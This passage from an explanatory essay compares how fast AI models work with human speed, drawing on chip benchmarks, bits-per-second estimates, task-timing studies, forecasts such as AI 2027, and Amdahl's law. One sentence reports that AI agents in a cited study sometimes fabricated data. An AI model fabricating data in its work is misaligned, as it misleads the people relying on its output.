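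Taalas goes further and builds the parameters into the chip's circuits, much as the commenter on Erdil's essay had proposed. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), changing anything in the model beyond a small add-on requires a new chip. Taalas's HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B at 59 microseconds per token. The model has 32 layers, so each layer takes about 1.8 microseconds, and a neural step of 5 milliseconds is 2,700 times as long. This result is the table's strongest support for the view that the speed of components carries over to whole systems, but the model is small and dates from 2024.

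### Ten bits per second

A well-known estimate of how slow people are is also based on output speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech argue that human behavior carries about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and memorizing cards. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits per second.

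By the same method, Fable 5.2 produces about 390 bits per second, 39 times as much as the typist.

The estimate counts only what changes the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that this leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. A person who walks while talking constantly adjusts dozens of muscles, and none of those adjustments appear in the words.

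The estimate is also a poor measure of thinking. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces five bits, or about 0.03 bits per second, but is surely thinking at least as hard as a typist. In *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990), Korba tried to measure silent thought by asking people to solve verbal problems in their heads and then spell out what they had thought. Written out in full, their inner speech came to more than 4,000 words per minute, close to Fable 5.2's output. The figure is shaky because it relies on people's accounts of their own thoughts. Still, a model's reasoning may have less of a speed advantage over human thought than over human speech.

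### From tokens to finished tasks

Models now write a lot of reasoning before they answer. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 takes 232 seconds to begin its answer. At 103 tokens per second, that is enough time to write about 18,000 words, which would take a person two hours to say aloud.

The time a model takes on a task can depend more on how much it writes than on how fast it writes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives times for the model's five effort settings on a set of demanding tasks. At the lowest setting, the model took 3.1 minutes per task and scored 43, and at the highest it took 19.2 minutes and scored 57. Fable 5.2 writes about twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra but took 44 minutes per task, and scored 65. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates these times by dividing the number of tokens by the output speed, so they exclude time spent waiting for programs the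 model runs.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, publishes their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model takes. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes or in two days.

For METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues gave 61 experts and several AI agents the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Given two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. Given eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and given 32 hours over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved greatly since then, so the experts' lead is out of date.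 But the results show that the agents' speed advantage can depend on how good the work has to be, since they reached a modest score much sooner than the experts and a high score later or not at all.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Zora Wang, Yijia Shao and colleagues compared AI agents with 48 human workers on jobs such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents took 88 percent less time, making them about eight times as fast, but they did worse work and sometimes fabricated data.

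The largest speed-up comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a collection of professional tasks that took experts about seven hours each. GPT-5 produced its answers about 90 times as fast. OpenAI then modeled an expert who tries GPT-5, checks the answer, and does the job by hand if the answer isn't good enough. In this scenario, the speed-up fell to between 1.1 and 1.4 times. Better models will fail less often, but somebody may still have to check their answers. If checking takes an hour, even an instant and perfect answer makes a seven-hour job only seven times faster.

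AI has been slower than people at operating ordinary computer programs. Reyna Abhyankar and colleagues found in *OSWorld-Human* (2025) that agents took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. The agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary and consulted a language model at each one. Agents have been getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a newer version of the test, the model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with about 75. This comparison is between two models and doesn't show how either compares with a person.

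The clearest comparisons in mathematics come from contests. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems. They needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for others, while contestants had nine hours in total. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five problems within the contestants' time limit. At the 2025 world finals for university programming teams, a version of Gemini solved eight problems in 45 minutes and ten within three hours. The best human team solved eleven in five hours.

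### Two forecasts of working speed

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that powerful AI would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated the range in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He was hardly forecasting faster machines, because he thought the AI of 2024 already worked at about that speed. It could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds, and he noted that the slowdown from larger models had so far roughly cancelled out the speedup from faster chips. Fable 5.2 writes a 500-word page in under 7 seconds, but it may reason for several minutes first.

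In writing speed alone, the leading models of 2026 are within Amodei's range, and some specialized systems are far above it. When timed comparisons of whole tasks include the time people spend checking, most of the results are near or below the bottom of the range.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a leading company that has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers in March 2027, each sped up 30 times. By September in the scenario, the company has 300,000 copies of a better system that thinks about 50 times as fast as people, so each copy experiences about a year every week. If a person thinks at ten tokens per second, three times the speed of speech, then 50 times is 500 tokens per second. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed that speed on Cerebras chips by August 2026, but it lacked the research ability of the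 systems in the scenario.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, pushed its forecast date for fully automated programming several years later in December 2025, then reversed part of that change in April 2026. The revisions are more about when such systems will arrive than how fast they will think.

### When a tenth of the work cannot be hurried

Wiener's point about the slowest part applies to AI agents too. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to track down a fault in a driver. The fix was one line, but finding it took 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts. If each restart and test takes five minutes, all 18 take an hour and a half, however fast the AI writes.

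Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 10 days of waiting that nobody can shorten. A millionfold speed-up reduces the other 90 days to about 8 seconds, but the project still takes just over 10 days, so it finishes slightly less than ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of the work cannot be sped up and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1/(*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*) times faster.

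| Share that cannot be hurried | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest a million times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 percent | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, speeding up the rest from 10 to 100 times human speed nearly doubles the overall speed, while going from 100 to a million times adds less than 10%.

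Both forecasts allow for this. In *AI 2027*, the programmers who work 30 times faster make the company's research on better algorithms only 4 times faster, partly because they have to wait for experiments. By the formula, the slow share is about 22 percent. Amodei expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which is about 10 times faster. If the AI works 100 times faster than people, the slow share is about 9 percent. These shares are rough because both forecasts also assume many copies working at once.

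In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive mainly at the pace at which people and organizations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so their argument is stronger for work such as management or policy, where people have to judge the results, than for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI to electric power, which gave factories little benefit until their owners rearranged whole buildings around it, a change that took decades.

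The usual reply is that the slow share is not fixed. Amodei wrote that delays elsewhere would at first limit what intelligence could achieve, but that it would increasingly be used to get around them. AI developers have a strong reason to look for ways to do this, because once the fast part of the 100-day project takes 8 seconds, halving the 10 days of waiting doubles the speed of the whole project. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that AI researchers short of computing power could run smaller experiments, design them better and abandon bad ones sooner.

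How well this works depends on the reason for the delay. An AI system could take over code review tomorrow if a company trusted it to, so the delay there is the time it takes to earn that trust. Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and a drug with a large effect is easier to test. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter, but it does little to shorten a trial of a drug meant to prevent a disease that takes ten years to develop. New companies built around AI agents would have no old routines to change, although their customers, suppliers and regulators still would.
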